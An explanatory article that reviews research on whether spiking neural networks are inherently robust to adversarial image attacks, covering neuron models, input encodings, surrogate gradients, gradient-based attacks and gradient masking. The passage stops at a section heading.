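# Are spiking neural networks harder to attack? The claims and the evidence

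## What is a spiking neural network, and how is one attacked?

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over several time steps. The units of an ordinary artificial neural network (ANN) send continuous values, and the network computes its answer in a single pass. Spiking networks imitate how biological neurons signal, and engineers value them chiefly because they can run on very little power. Researchers mostly test them on image classification, where the best now come close to ordinary networks in accuracy.

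Both kinds of network are open to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Some researchers have claimed that spikes make a network inherently harder to fool. Others reply that the standard attacks work badly on spiking networks for technical reasons, and that much of the apparent resistance disappears under better attacks. Both claims depend on how a spiking neuron converts input into output and how an attacker works out which pixels to change.

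### The neuron

The usual unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running sum of its input, the membrane potential u, and compares it with a firing threshold θ. Bu, Ding and colleagues, in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, write the update at time step t as

u(t) = λ·u(t−1) + Σ w_j·s_j(t) + b

Here s_j(t) is 1 if neuron j in the layer below fired at step t and 0 otherwise, w_j is the weight of its connection, and b is a constant. The leak λ is the fraction of the old potential that carries over to the next step. When u(t) reaches θ, the neuron emits a spike and its potential resets. A hard reset returns the potential to its resting value, usually 0, while a soft reset subtracts θ and keeps any excess. If λ = 1, nothing leaks, and the neuron is called an integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron.

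Suppose a neuron with leak 0.5, threshold 1 and a hard reset to 0 receives the same input at each of four steps. The table shows its potential after each input arrives.

| Constant input | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 (spike, reset) | 0.60 | one spike, at step 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.825 | 0.963 | 1.031 (spike, reset) | one spike, at step 4 |
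| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | no spike |

An input of 0.65 would produce the same output as 0.60. Near a boundary, a change of 0.01 can flip the output, since an input of 0.54 produces a spike at step 4 and 0.53 produces none in four steps. The output also depends on the number of steps. An input of 0.51 would not make this neuron fire until step 6. An input of 0.50 never makes it fire, because the leak eventually removes potential as fast as the input adds it. Without leak, the neuron would fire at steps 2 and 4 on an input of 0.50.

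The two resets produce different spike counts on stronger inputs. With an input of 0.95, the neuron above fires twice in four steps, but with a soft reset it would fire three times because the excess from one spike counts towards the next.

Papers also scale the input differently, which makes their leak values hard to compare. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the incoming signal by 1 − λ in its standard neuron. With that scaling, our neuron would receive 0.30 instead of 0.60 and would never fire, even though its leak value would still be 0.5.

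A spike is either 0 or 1, so a connection only has to add its weight or do nothing. Neuromorphic chips, which emulate spiking neurons directly, can therefore avoid energy-intensive floating-point multiplications, as Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) explain in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*.

### From image to spikes

A photograph has no time dimension, so the designer must decide what the network receives at each step. With direct encoding, the first layer receives the same pixel values at every step, multiplies them by its weights as an ordinary network would, and passes the result to spiking neurons, which emit the first spikes. Poisson encoding, which many papers call rate coding, turns the pixels themselves into spikes. A pixel with brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, fires at each step with probability 0.6. Over ten steps it emits six spikes on average,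 but a single run may well give four or eight, so the input for the same picture varies from run to run.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, trained matching networks with both encodings on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories). Direct encoding was generally more accurate, especially with few time steps, and its lead grew with the difficulty of the dataset. The randomness of Poisson encoding can lower accuracy by several percentage points. Bu and colleagues compared the two encodings using the same architecture, non-leaky neurons and 16 time steps. Their direct-encoded network classified 93.03% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and their Poisson-encoded network 86.72%. Most recent work on attacks uses direct encoding, commonly with 4 to 16 steps.

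### Two ways to obtain a network

The first way is conversion, in which an engineer trains an ordinary network, copies its weights into a spiking network of the same shape, and uses firing rates (spikes divided by time steps) in place of the continuous values. This works because a non-leaky neuron's firing rate can match its input. With threshold 1, a soft reset and a constant input of 0.6, the neuron fires at steps 2, 4 and 5 over five time steps, a rate of 3/5 = 0.6. A negative input gives a rate of 0, and an input above 1 gives a rate of 1. The rate therefore follows the rectified linear unit, the standard activation of ordinary networks, except that it stops at 1. The rectified linear unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise.

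The match is only approximate over short runs. After four steps, the same neuron has fired twice, a rate of 0.5. Such errors accumulate through the layers, and engineers correct for them by rebalancing weights and thresholds or by training the converted network further. Conversion also makes attacks easier, because the original network has well-defined gradients and shares its weights with the spiking one. An attacker can craft adversarial examples on the original and use them on the converted network.

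The second way is to train the spiking network directly. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as STBP. It treats a network that runs for T steps as T linked copies of the same network and sends the error L backwards through all of them. For a single neuron the rule is

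∂L/∂u(t) = ∂L/∂s(t) · ∂s(t)/∂u(t) + ∂L/∂u(t+1) · ∂u(t+1)/∂u(t)

The first term passes the error down through the layers via the neuron's spike, and the second passes it back through time via the potential the neuron retained. If the neuron did not fire at step t, the last factor is λ, so with a leak of 0.5 the error signal on this path shrinks to an eighth of its size over three such steps. Training uses the result to adjust the weights. Continuing the same calculation down to the pixels gives the gradient of the error with respect to the image, which is what an attacker needs.

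### The missing derivative

One factor in the rule, the derivative of the spike with respect to the potential, is unusable. The spike s(t) is a step function of the potential, equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the derivative is 0 on both sides of the threshold and infinite exactly at it, where a potential almost never sits. In the worked neuron, every input between about 0.572 and 0.666 gives one spike at step 3, so the slope of the output there is 0. Every path that carries an error back through a spike includes this factor, so the true gradient at the pixels is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for training the network or attacking it.

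The remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network runs forward with its real, all-or-nothing spikes, and only in the backward calculation does a smooth function replace the derivative of the step. A common choice is the derivative of a scaled arctangent. With x = u − θ, the distance of the potential from the threshold, Wang and colleagues write it as

g(x) = α / (2·(1 + (π·α·x/2)²))

The parameter α sets the sharpness of the curve, while the area under it stays at 1. With α = 2 the curve is low and wide. Its value is 1 at the threshold and still 0.39 at a distance of 0.4, which is where the neuron in the worked example stood after its first input of 0.60. With α = 10 the value is 5 at the threshold and only 0.12 at that distance. A sharper curve is closer to the true derivative, but it passes little gradient through neurons that are far from firing. A wider curve passes more, at the expense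 of describing those neurons less accurately.

It is doubtful whether the surrogate is really a gradient. Neftci and colleagues suggested thinking of it as the gradient of a smoothed version of the error, and illustrated this along a single line through a small network's weights. *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that surrogate gradients are not, in general, the gradient of any such smoothed error. But it finds a theoretical basis for them in networks whose neurons fire at random, where the surrogate corresponds to the derivative of the firing probability. Most attack studies use deterministic networks, where an attacker has no guarantee that even a tiny step along the surrogate gradient increases the network's error.

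Training tolerates this approximation well. Neftci and colleagues surveyed networks trained with different surrogate shapes and judged that success did not depend crucially on the details. Attacks may tolerate it less well. During training, the weights adjust over many thousands of images to suit the chosen approximation. An attacker has only fixed weights and one image, and needs to know which way to change each pixel.

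### The attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) formally define adversarial examples in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let x be an image that a classifier correctly assigns to class c. An adversarial example is another valid image z, no further than ε from x, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The usual distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR images, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image at once, each by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

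Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a neuron in the first layer sums ten pixels, each with a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, and the clean image gives it an input of 0.60. An attacker who lowers every positively weighted pixel by 8/255 (about 0.031) and raises every negatively weighted one by the same amount reduces the sum by 10 × 0.5 × 0.031, or about 0.16. The input falls to 0.44, and the neuron in the worked example stops firing. With direct encoding, the shift repeats at every time step.

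The attacker's problem is to find the right sign for each pixel in a network with many layers, and the gradient of the loss L (the measure of error that training minimises) supplies it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full permitted size:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇L(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of fixed size η, and recomputes the gradient after each:

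x(k+1) = Π(x(k) + η·sign(∇L(x(k))))

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Despite its name, the method uses gradient ascent to look for the point within the budget where the loss is highest. It may start at the clean image or at a random point nearby.

The fixed step is a weakness, since the result depends heavily on a value that the attacker has to guess. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed to remove the guess, starts with a step of 2ε and adds momentum:

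z(k+1) = Π(x(k) + η(k)·sign(∇L(x(k))))

x(k+1) = Π(x(k) + 0.75·(z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25·(x(k) − x(k−1)))

APGD checks whether to halve its step size at set checkpoints, which fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. The attacker chooses only the number of iterations. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models.

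Croce and Hein then combined two variants of APGD with two other attacks and ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from papers that had proposed robust models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% below the published figure. Overestimated robustness was therefore a common problem across the field before it took up spiking networks.

All three attacks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can normally calculate gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must either query the network and observe its outputs or craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they also work on the target. In a spiking network, even a white-box attacker has no usable derivative and must choose a surrogate derivative.

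### Scoring an attack

Papers report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs that the attack causes the network to misclassify, but the denominator varies. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, attack only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so that its existing mistakes do not count as successes. Bu and colleagues define the rate as the proportion of samples that fool the network, but their figures show that they also count only images it had classified correctly. One of their networks has a clean accuracy of 93.06% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FGSM with STBP gradients at 8/255 has a success rate of 86.2777% against it, which is 8,029 of the 9,306 images it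 had classified correctly. It still classifies the other 1,277 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 12.77%. After five steps of PGD, it classifies only 47 images correctly, or 0.47%.

If an attack's success rate is measured only on images the network classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, so the two scores can rank networks differently. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of the images that a 50%-accurate network classified correctly, and on 60% of those that a 90%-accurate network classified correctly. The first network looks more robust by success rate, but its robust accuracy is 30%, compared with 36% for the second.

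### Two explanations for a failed attack

An attack on a spiking network can fail because the network resists it or because the attacker's gradient has failed, and the score alone does not show which. The network may resist because its neurons leak, so the effect of old input fades, and because they absorb small changes that stay below their threshold. But the attack may also miss adversarial examples well within the budget because its surrogate gradient points the wrong way, a failure known as gradient masking. Kim and colleagues measured up to about 20% higher accuracy under attack with Poisson encoding than with direct encoding and counted this as an advantage in robustness. Yet they explained that the attack is ineffective because the attacker has to approximate the gradient of the random spike generator, which would mean the protection lasts only until someone finds a better approximation.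 Wang and colleagues conclude from their own stronger attacks that the field has significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. One successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at a given budget, but any number of failures shows only that those attacks did not work.

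## Why were spiking networks thought to be harder to attack?

Around 2019, attackers kept breaking the defences of ordinary networks, and some researchers began to look for networks that resist adversarial examples without any added defence. Sharmin, Panda and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks*, proposed spiking networks because Poisson spikes make their input noisy from the start. A year later, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, attributed the resistance to particular properties of spikes and neurons. These and related papers make four main arguments.

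### Four arguments and their weak points

The simplest argument is that binary activations absorb small changes. The neuron in the earlier worked example fires once, at step 3, whether its input is 0.60 or 0.65, so a perturbation that moves the input between those values never reaches the next layer. A rectified linear unit would pass on the whole 0.05. In 2020, Sharmin and colleagues illustrated this by feeding a clean image and its adversarial version to a layer of rectified linear units and to a layer of LIF neurons. They measured the perturbation by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. It was 0.6 at the input, 0.6 after the rectified linear units, and 0.3 after the LIF neurons.

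However, a neuron amplifies small input changes that cross a firing boundary instead of absorbing them. If the input of the neuron in the worked example drops from 0.54 to 0.53, its firing rate over four steps drops from 0.25 to 0, which is 25 times the change in the input. An attacker with a good gradient looks for such boundaries in many neurons at once. The image test also measures only the size of the perturbation. If the LIF layer halves both the perturbation and the differences between a cat and a dog, the attack is no harder.

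Leak is supposed to help because it makes a neuron forget. With λ = 0.5, a disturbance halves at every step, and a sixteenth of it remains after four. Chowdhury, Lee and Roy (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Leak in Spiking Neural Networks*, analysed the neuron as a filter and found that leak removes the fast-changing part of the input, which made their networks more robust to noisy spikes. But an adversarial perturbation of a still picture does not flicker as noise does. With direct encoding it arrives unchanged at every step, and a neuron that has not yet fired holds after n steps the potential

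u(n) = (x + δ)·(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

where x is the clean input and δ the perturbation. The leak scales both by the same factor. A constant perturbation has frequency zero, and a filter that removes high frequencies lets it through. Even the direction of the filtering effect is in dispute. *Spiking Neural Networks Need High Frequency Information* (2025) also treats the neuron as a low-pass filter, but derives a preference for low frequencies that grows as λ approaches 1, which means as the leak weakens. In 2023, Bu and colleagues had already concluded from their own attacks that rate-coded networks of LIF neurons are not secure.

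Leak also makes a neuron fire less often, and this leads to the argument from sparsity, according to which a network with few spikes gives a perturbation few paths to travel along. For a constant input V and a threshold θ, Sharmin and colleagues derived in 2020 that a neuron fires every n steps, where

1/n = log λ / log(rλ − (r − 1)), with r = θ/V

If the input is a tenth of the threshold (r = 10), a neuron without leak fires at every 10th step. At λ = 0.95 the formula gives n = 13.5, so the neuron fires at every 14th step, and at λ = 0.9 it never fires. The formula assumes that training doesn't change the neuron's input. The paper's justification is that all its networks started from the same weights. In their experiments, however, Chowdhury and colleagues found that leak made activity less sparse, "contrary to the common notion".

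It is also unclear which count of spikes should matter. *HIRE-SNN* (Kundu, Pedram and Beerel, 2021) distinguished a neuron's total spikes over a run from its spikes per time step. A neuron that fires 4 times in 8 steps is sparser by the first count than one that fires 20 times in 100 steps, but denser by the second. Similarly, the paper found that deep networks with direct input fired fewer spikes per neuron over a run than networks with Poisson input, but more per time step, especially in the early convolutional layers. Sparse activity can also cause gradient masking, since neurons far below their threshold pass on almost no surrogate gradient.

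The last argument is that encoding the input can remove small perturbations. If an encoder rounds each pixel to a coarse grid, a change that stays within one cell of the grid disappears. With 16 levels (4 bits), which lie 17 apart on the 0–255 scale, a change of 8 moves roughly 47% of pixels to the next level and leaves the others where they were. With 4 levels (2 bits), which lie 85 apart, it moves only about 9%. But each of those pixels changes by 85, so rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels while the average change is still 8.

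Poisson encoding works differently. Its random spikes average to the pixel value, so any protection comes from the noise. A pixel of brightness 0.6 fires about 60 times in 100 steps, give or take 5. A change of 8/255 shifts that count by about 3, which is less than the noise. If 100 pixels all change in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to about 314 spikes, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, to about 49. With 10 steps instead of 100, the total shift is about 31 spikes and the noise about 15. Shorter runs therefore hide more of the perturbation, but also more of the image. *RSC-SNN* (2024) accordingly explains the benefit of Poisson encoding through randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input and for which earlier research had established guarantees.

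### A deep belief network and a single image

The early experiments tested few of these mechanisms directly. Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas (2021) observed in *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that the existing claims of resilience were based on tests against few attack models.

*Is Spiking Secure?* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) compared a spiking deep belief network with an ordinary network that had the same layer sizes (784, 500, 500 and 10 units). In a deep belief network, each layer in turn learns to model its input without labels, and then supervised training adds a classifier. The spiking network classified 96.2% of the MNIST test images correctly and the ordinary one 97.13%, so their accuracy on clean images was close, although they had learned by quite different methods.

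Their black-box attack uses no gradient. At each iteration it tries slightly increasing and decreasing each pixel in a square window, and records how each change affects the gap between the probability of the attacker's target class and the highest probability of any other class. It then changes the ten most useful pixels by 10% of the intensity range, favoring busy areas where people are less likely to notice. It stops when a measure of visible distance from the original image exceeds 22.

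The comparison used one test image, a five that the attack tried to make the networks read as a three. The attack fooled the ordinary network at iteration 14 with a 5 × 5 window and at iteration 11 with a 7 × 7 window. With the smaller window, it did not fool the spiking network, whose probability for a three rose to 31.08% at iteration 20 and fell to 11.80% one iteration later. With the larger window, the spiking network misread the image at iteration 9, giving 50.60% to the three and 0% to the five, but returned to the five at iteration 10 with 64.94%. The image that fooled it was at a distance of 10.91, about half the distance the attack needed to fool the ordinary network.

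Marchisio and colleagues took this as a sign that spiking networks are more robust to targeted attacks, but one image is too little evidence for that, and the results for this one are mixed. The jumps between iterations suggest that the attack may have been following noise, because neurons that fire at random can give different outputs for the same image, which can mislead an attack that compares the effects of tiny changes. The paper also reports a test with random noise on all test images, in which the spiking network's accuracy fell to 77.07% at a noise magnitude of 0.1 and to 48.23% at 0.15. It has no matching curve for the ordinary network, so the test doesn't show which of the two handles noise better.

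### VGG-9 on CIFAR-10

In their 2019 study, Sharmin and colleagues moved to colour photographs and a larger network, the nine-layer convolutional VGG-9. They compared three versions on CIFAR-10:

- an ordinary network with 89.5% clean accuracy;
- a converted spiking network with IF neurons and 2,000 time steps, at 85.6%;
- a spiking network that they trained directly, with LIF neurons and 70 steps, at 87.1%.

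They attacked the networks with FGSM, a variant with a random first step, and iterated versions with two, five or seven steps, mostly at budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. To get around the spiking networks' missing derivative, they copied the spiking weights into an ordinary network of the same shape, fed it the spike trains averaged over time, and took the gradient from that network.

Under most white-box attacks, the spiking networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network. FGSM at 8/255 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 27.8 points to 61.7%, the directly trained spiking network's by 35.5 points to 51.6%, and the converted one's by 43.5 points to 42.1%. The spiking networks lost less only under a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong class. If anything, these figures overstate the spiking networks' robustness, because the attacker used the gradient of a stand-in.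 Increasing the number of steps from two to seven also made little difference against the directly trained network. Extra steps normally strengthen an attack, so the later gradients were probably poor, which again suggests that the attack understated the network's vulnerability.

The claim of resistance came from black-box tests, in which the researchers made adversarial images on one separately trained network and showed them to all three targets. The spiking networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, and Sharmin and colleagues conjectured that random spikes spread over time caused the difference. But they compared drops in accuracy, and the spiking networks started 2.4 and 3.9 points lower, so they could lose less and still end up less accurate. The source of the images may also have biased the comparison. Even the images described as crafted from a spiking network came from the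 gradient of an ordinary network with a spiking network's weights, and such images may transfer more easily to another ordinary network than to a spiking one.

### Converted and further-trained networks

Later work cites the 2020 paper most often for inherent robustness, and its comparison was more careful. Sharmin and colleagues used VGG5 and ResNet20, two convolutional networks of different design, on CIFAR-10, and VGG11 on CIFAR-100. For each, they compared an ordinary network, a converted one with IF neurons and 2,500 time steps, and a further-trained one. The further-trained network started as a converted network and was then trained with surrogate gradients for 15 passes through the training images, using LIF neurons with λ = 0.99 and 100 or 200 time steps. Clean accuracy was well matched, with the further-trained network 0.7 to 2.7 points behind the ordinary one.

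All attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took seven steps of 2/255. White-box attacks on the spiking networks used a surrogate gradient in the hidden layers. At the input, they treated the time-averaged spike train as the image, which bypassed the random encoder. The black-box attacks used adversarial images generated from a separately trained non-spiking network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

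| Network and test | Ordinary | Converted | Further-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10, clean | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| VGG5, white-box PGD | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| VGG5, black-box PGD | 9.3 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, clean | 88.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ResNet20, white-box PGD | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ResNet20, black-box PGD | 41.5 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100, clean | 67.1 | 66.8 | 64.4 |
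| VGG11, white-box PGD | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| VGG11, black-box PGD | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

The converted networks send binary spikes through every layer, but they did no better than the ordinary networks under black-box attack. This counts against the idea that binary spikes alone protect a network. According to the paper, this is because averaging over 2,500 steps turns the spikes back into something close to a continuous value.

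The further-trained networks beat the ordinary ones by 0.9 to 6.7 points in every black-box PGD test. In the white-box tests they were 2 to 3 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points behind on CIFAR-100. No network kept more than 8.5% accuracy under white-box PGD, even with only seven steps, so none was robust in practice.

Sharmin and colleagues also made adversarial images on each type of VGG5 and tested them on the others. FGSM images from an ordinary network reduced another ordinary network's accuracy to 18.9%, while images from a further-trained spiking network reduced it only to 31.3%. With PGD the figures were 4.7% and 13.8%. The spiking network's surrogate gradients therefore produced weaker attacks even against a target without spikes. The white-box attacks on spiking networks used the same surrogate gradients, so the spiking networks' lead of two or three points in those tests may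 reflect only weaker attacks. In the 2019 study, by contrast, spiking networks were the stronger source of attacks when the gradients came from an ordinary copy. Sharmin and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the strength of the white-box attack differs between network types, and based their conclusion on the black-box results.

Those results are not very stable. In the second experiment, on PGD images made from an ordinary VGG5, accuracy was 4.7% for the ordinary target, 11.6% for the converted network and 9.7% for the further-trained one. The corresponding figures in the table above, from what appears to be the same kind of test, are 9.3%, 9.6% and 16.0%. The further-trained network beat the ordinary one both times, but the two spiking networks swapped order, and the differences between the tests are nearly as large as the benefit being measured.

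The paper's evidence for its two mechanisms also came from black-box attacks on VGG5. As the number of steps fell from 150 to 50, with pixels rounded to 4 bits, the further-trained network's accuracy under FGSM rose by about 5 points and its clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. The converted network's accuracy under attack did not change with the number of steps between 300 and 2,000. It rose only with coarser rounding, from about 21% at 4 bits to about 28% at 2 bits, and an ordinary network could use that rounding just as well. When the researchers trained networks with more leak, down to λ = 0.95, accuracy under attack rose by 3 to 6 points. These results show that attack images made on an ordinary network transfer less well to spiking networks with short runs and more leak, but the tests did not include an attacker with access to the spiking network itself.

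### Thresholds and time windows

El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, tested how much robustness depends on the firing threshold and the number of time steps. They trained a spiking version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST at a grid of settings around the default threshold of 1 and 64 steps. They dropped settings with clean accuracy below 70% and attacked the rest with white-box PGD.

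Networks with almost the same accuracy on clean images differed greatly in their robustness to attack. With a firing threshold of 0.25 and 56 time steps, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% at an attack budget of 1. With a threshold of 0.75 and 72 steps, it fell only 6 points, from 97%. A threshold of 1 with 48 steps gave up to 85% higher robustness than an ordinary LeNet-5, while a threshold of 2.25 with 56 steps did worse than the LeNet-5. El-Allami and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are inherently robust, but only with well-chosen settings.

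The attack budgets make this hard to accept. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any digit into any other, and no classifier can be right about both. If a network keeps about 91% accuracy under those conditions, the attack has failed to find images that certainly exist, so the accuracy is not evidence of resistance. If the researchers standardised the pixels, as is common with MNIST, a budget of 1 would be about 0.31 of the brightness range, which is still large. The paper doesn't report the pixel scaling, the number of PGD steps, or the surrogate used to compute the attacker's gradient.

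The surrogate could matter a good deal. The experiments ran on Norse, an open-source library for spiking networks, which now defaults to a surrogate called SuperSpike with a sharpness α of 100. Its formula is 1/(1 + α·|x|)², where x is again the distance from the threshold. It equals 1 at the threshold and about 0.0006 at a distance of 0.4, so a neuron that is not already about to fire passes back almost no gradient. The 2020 version may have had other settings, but in any case the attacker had exact gradients for the ordinary network and not for the spiking ones. The study does show that, under the same attack, measured accuracy depends heavily on threshold and time window, and that clean accuracy does not predict it. It does not show whether the best settings produce robust networks or networks with useless gradients.

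### Direct input with few time steps

By 2021 spiking networks no longer needed Poisson input or hundreds of time steps. Before introducing HIRE-SNN, their method for training with perturbed images, Kundu and colleagues checked whether the reported robustness carried over to the newer networks. They converted ordinary networks to spiking ones, then gave them 30 passes of surrogate-gradient training with direct encoding and 6 to 10 time steps. The attacks used almost the same settings as in 2020, with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 0.01. The surrogate used in training was triangular, largest at the threshold and falling to zero on either side, and the attack gradients presumably came from it too. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary network first and the spiking network second.

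| Network and dataset | Time steps | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 90.2 / 87.9 | 2.0 / 5.3 | 6.4 / 6.7 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.6 / 91.9 | 2.0 / 0.2 | 4.3 / 0.6 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 69.5 / 65.6 | 8.2 / 2.9 | 15.3 / 6.2 |
| ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 61.5 / 61.9 | 2.8 / 0.6 | 12.0 / 2.0 |

The spiking versions of the two deeper designs were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts under PGD in every case, although the spiking ResNet12 was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. The spiking VGG5 kept 35.5% accuracy under white-box FGSM, against 13.3% for the ordinary network, but its lead shrank to 3.3 points under seven-step PGD. On VGG11, using fewer time steps lowered clean accuracy without the gain under attack seen in the short Poisson runs of 2020. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to direct input,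 which puts nothing between the pixels and the first layer that an attacker would have to approximate.

They also retested the claim that LIF neurons shrink perturbations. They passed handwritten digits and their perturbed versions through a LIF layer at different values of λ, and the perturbation shrank only within a certain range of values. In two VGG5 networks that differed only in their random starting point, the perturbation sometimes grew from one layer to the next, whether or not the network classified the image correctly. These tests were small, with two images in the first and one in the second. The accuracy figures are firmer because the attacks succeeded, and a better surrogate or more steps could only lower the spiking networks' accuracy further.

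## Can the choice of gradient make a network look safer than it is?

Many of the results above are in doubt because the attacker may have followed a bad gradient. Researchers first ran into this problem with ordinary networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. With better gradients, and within the budgets the defenders had chosen, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

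Gradient masking of this kind has three common causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients depend on randomness in the network's computation, so one sample gives a poor estimate. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations. A spiking network can have all three, because its spikes have no usable derivative, Poisson encoding is random, and backpropagation multiplies many factors across layers and time steps.

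In the ICLR papers, the defender caused the gradient masking by adding something to the network. With a spiking network, the attacker can cause it by choosing a poor surrogate gradient, so the same trained network can look robust in one paper and defenceless in another.

The usual way around shattered gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation, works like a surrogate gradient for any operation that lacks a derivative. In their simplest case, a filter cleans up an image before classification and changes it so little that the attacker can treat the filter's derivative as 1. They also found that using the smooth approximation in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker or ineffective, so an attack on a spiking network should keep the real spikes in the forward pass.

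The approximation is much rougher for spikes than for an image filter. A neuron's output of 0 or 1 is not close to its potential, and the attacker has to approximate the spike at every layer and every time step. Even for the filter, the attack often needed more iterations because each step was inexact.

### Sharp and wide surrogates

The arctangent surrogate from the first section shows why no single shape is ideal. For a neuron 0.5 from its threshold, its value is about 0.29 at sharpness α = 2 and about 0.08 at α = 10. The backward calculation multiplies by such a value at each layer. The table shows the product of these values, without the weights, along a path through five layers where every neuron is equally far from its threshold.

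| Distance from threshold | α = 2, one layer | α = 2, five layers | α = 10, one layer | α = 10, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3,125 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.44 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.0020 | 0.080 | 0.0000032 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a uniformly small gradient doesn't weaken the attack. The attack depends instead on the relative weight of each path in the gradient. A path whose neurons are all 0.1 from their thresholds gets about 310 times as much weight as one whose neurons are all 0.5 away when α = 2, and about 1.9 million times as much when α = 10. With a sharp surrogate, the attacker therefore sees only the few paths on which every neuron is about to switch.

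A wide surrogate has the opposite fault, because much of its gradient can come from neurons whose output the attacker cannot change. In the earlier ten-pixel example, the attacker could shift a neuron's input by about 0.16 at each time step. With a leak of 0.5, that adds up to at most 0.31 in the potential, however long the network runs. Suppose that 10 neurons in a layer sit 0.1 below the threshold, where this shift can make them fire, and 100 sit 0.5 below, where it cannot. With α = 2 and equal weights, the 10 neurons contribute 9.1 to the gradient and the 100 contribute 29, about three quarters of the total. With α = 10, the figures are 14.4 and 8.0, so the useful neurons dominate within the layer, although a sharper surrogate hurts the gradient across many layers.

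Lun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, describe these faults as gradient vanishing for sharp surrogates and gradient mismatch for flat ones. Their experiments with a rectangular surrogate clearly show gradient vanishing. This surrogate is constant within half its width of the threshold and zero elsewhere. Against a spiking ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a width of 1, FGSM at 8/255 succeeded on 27.20% of images when the attacker used a width of 0.5, on 52.36% with a width of 1, and on 64.13% with a width of 2. They trained six versions of the network with different surrogates, and a wider rectangle gave a stronger attack on all of them. They did not test widths above 2, which might strengthen the attack further or make it fail through mismatch.

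### Seven surrogates against the same networks

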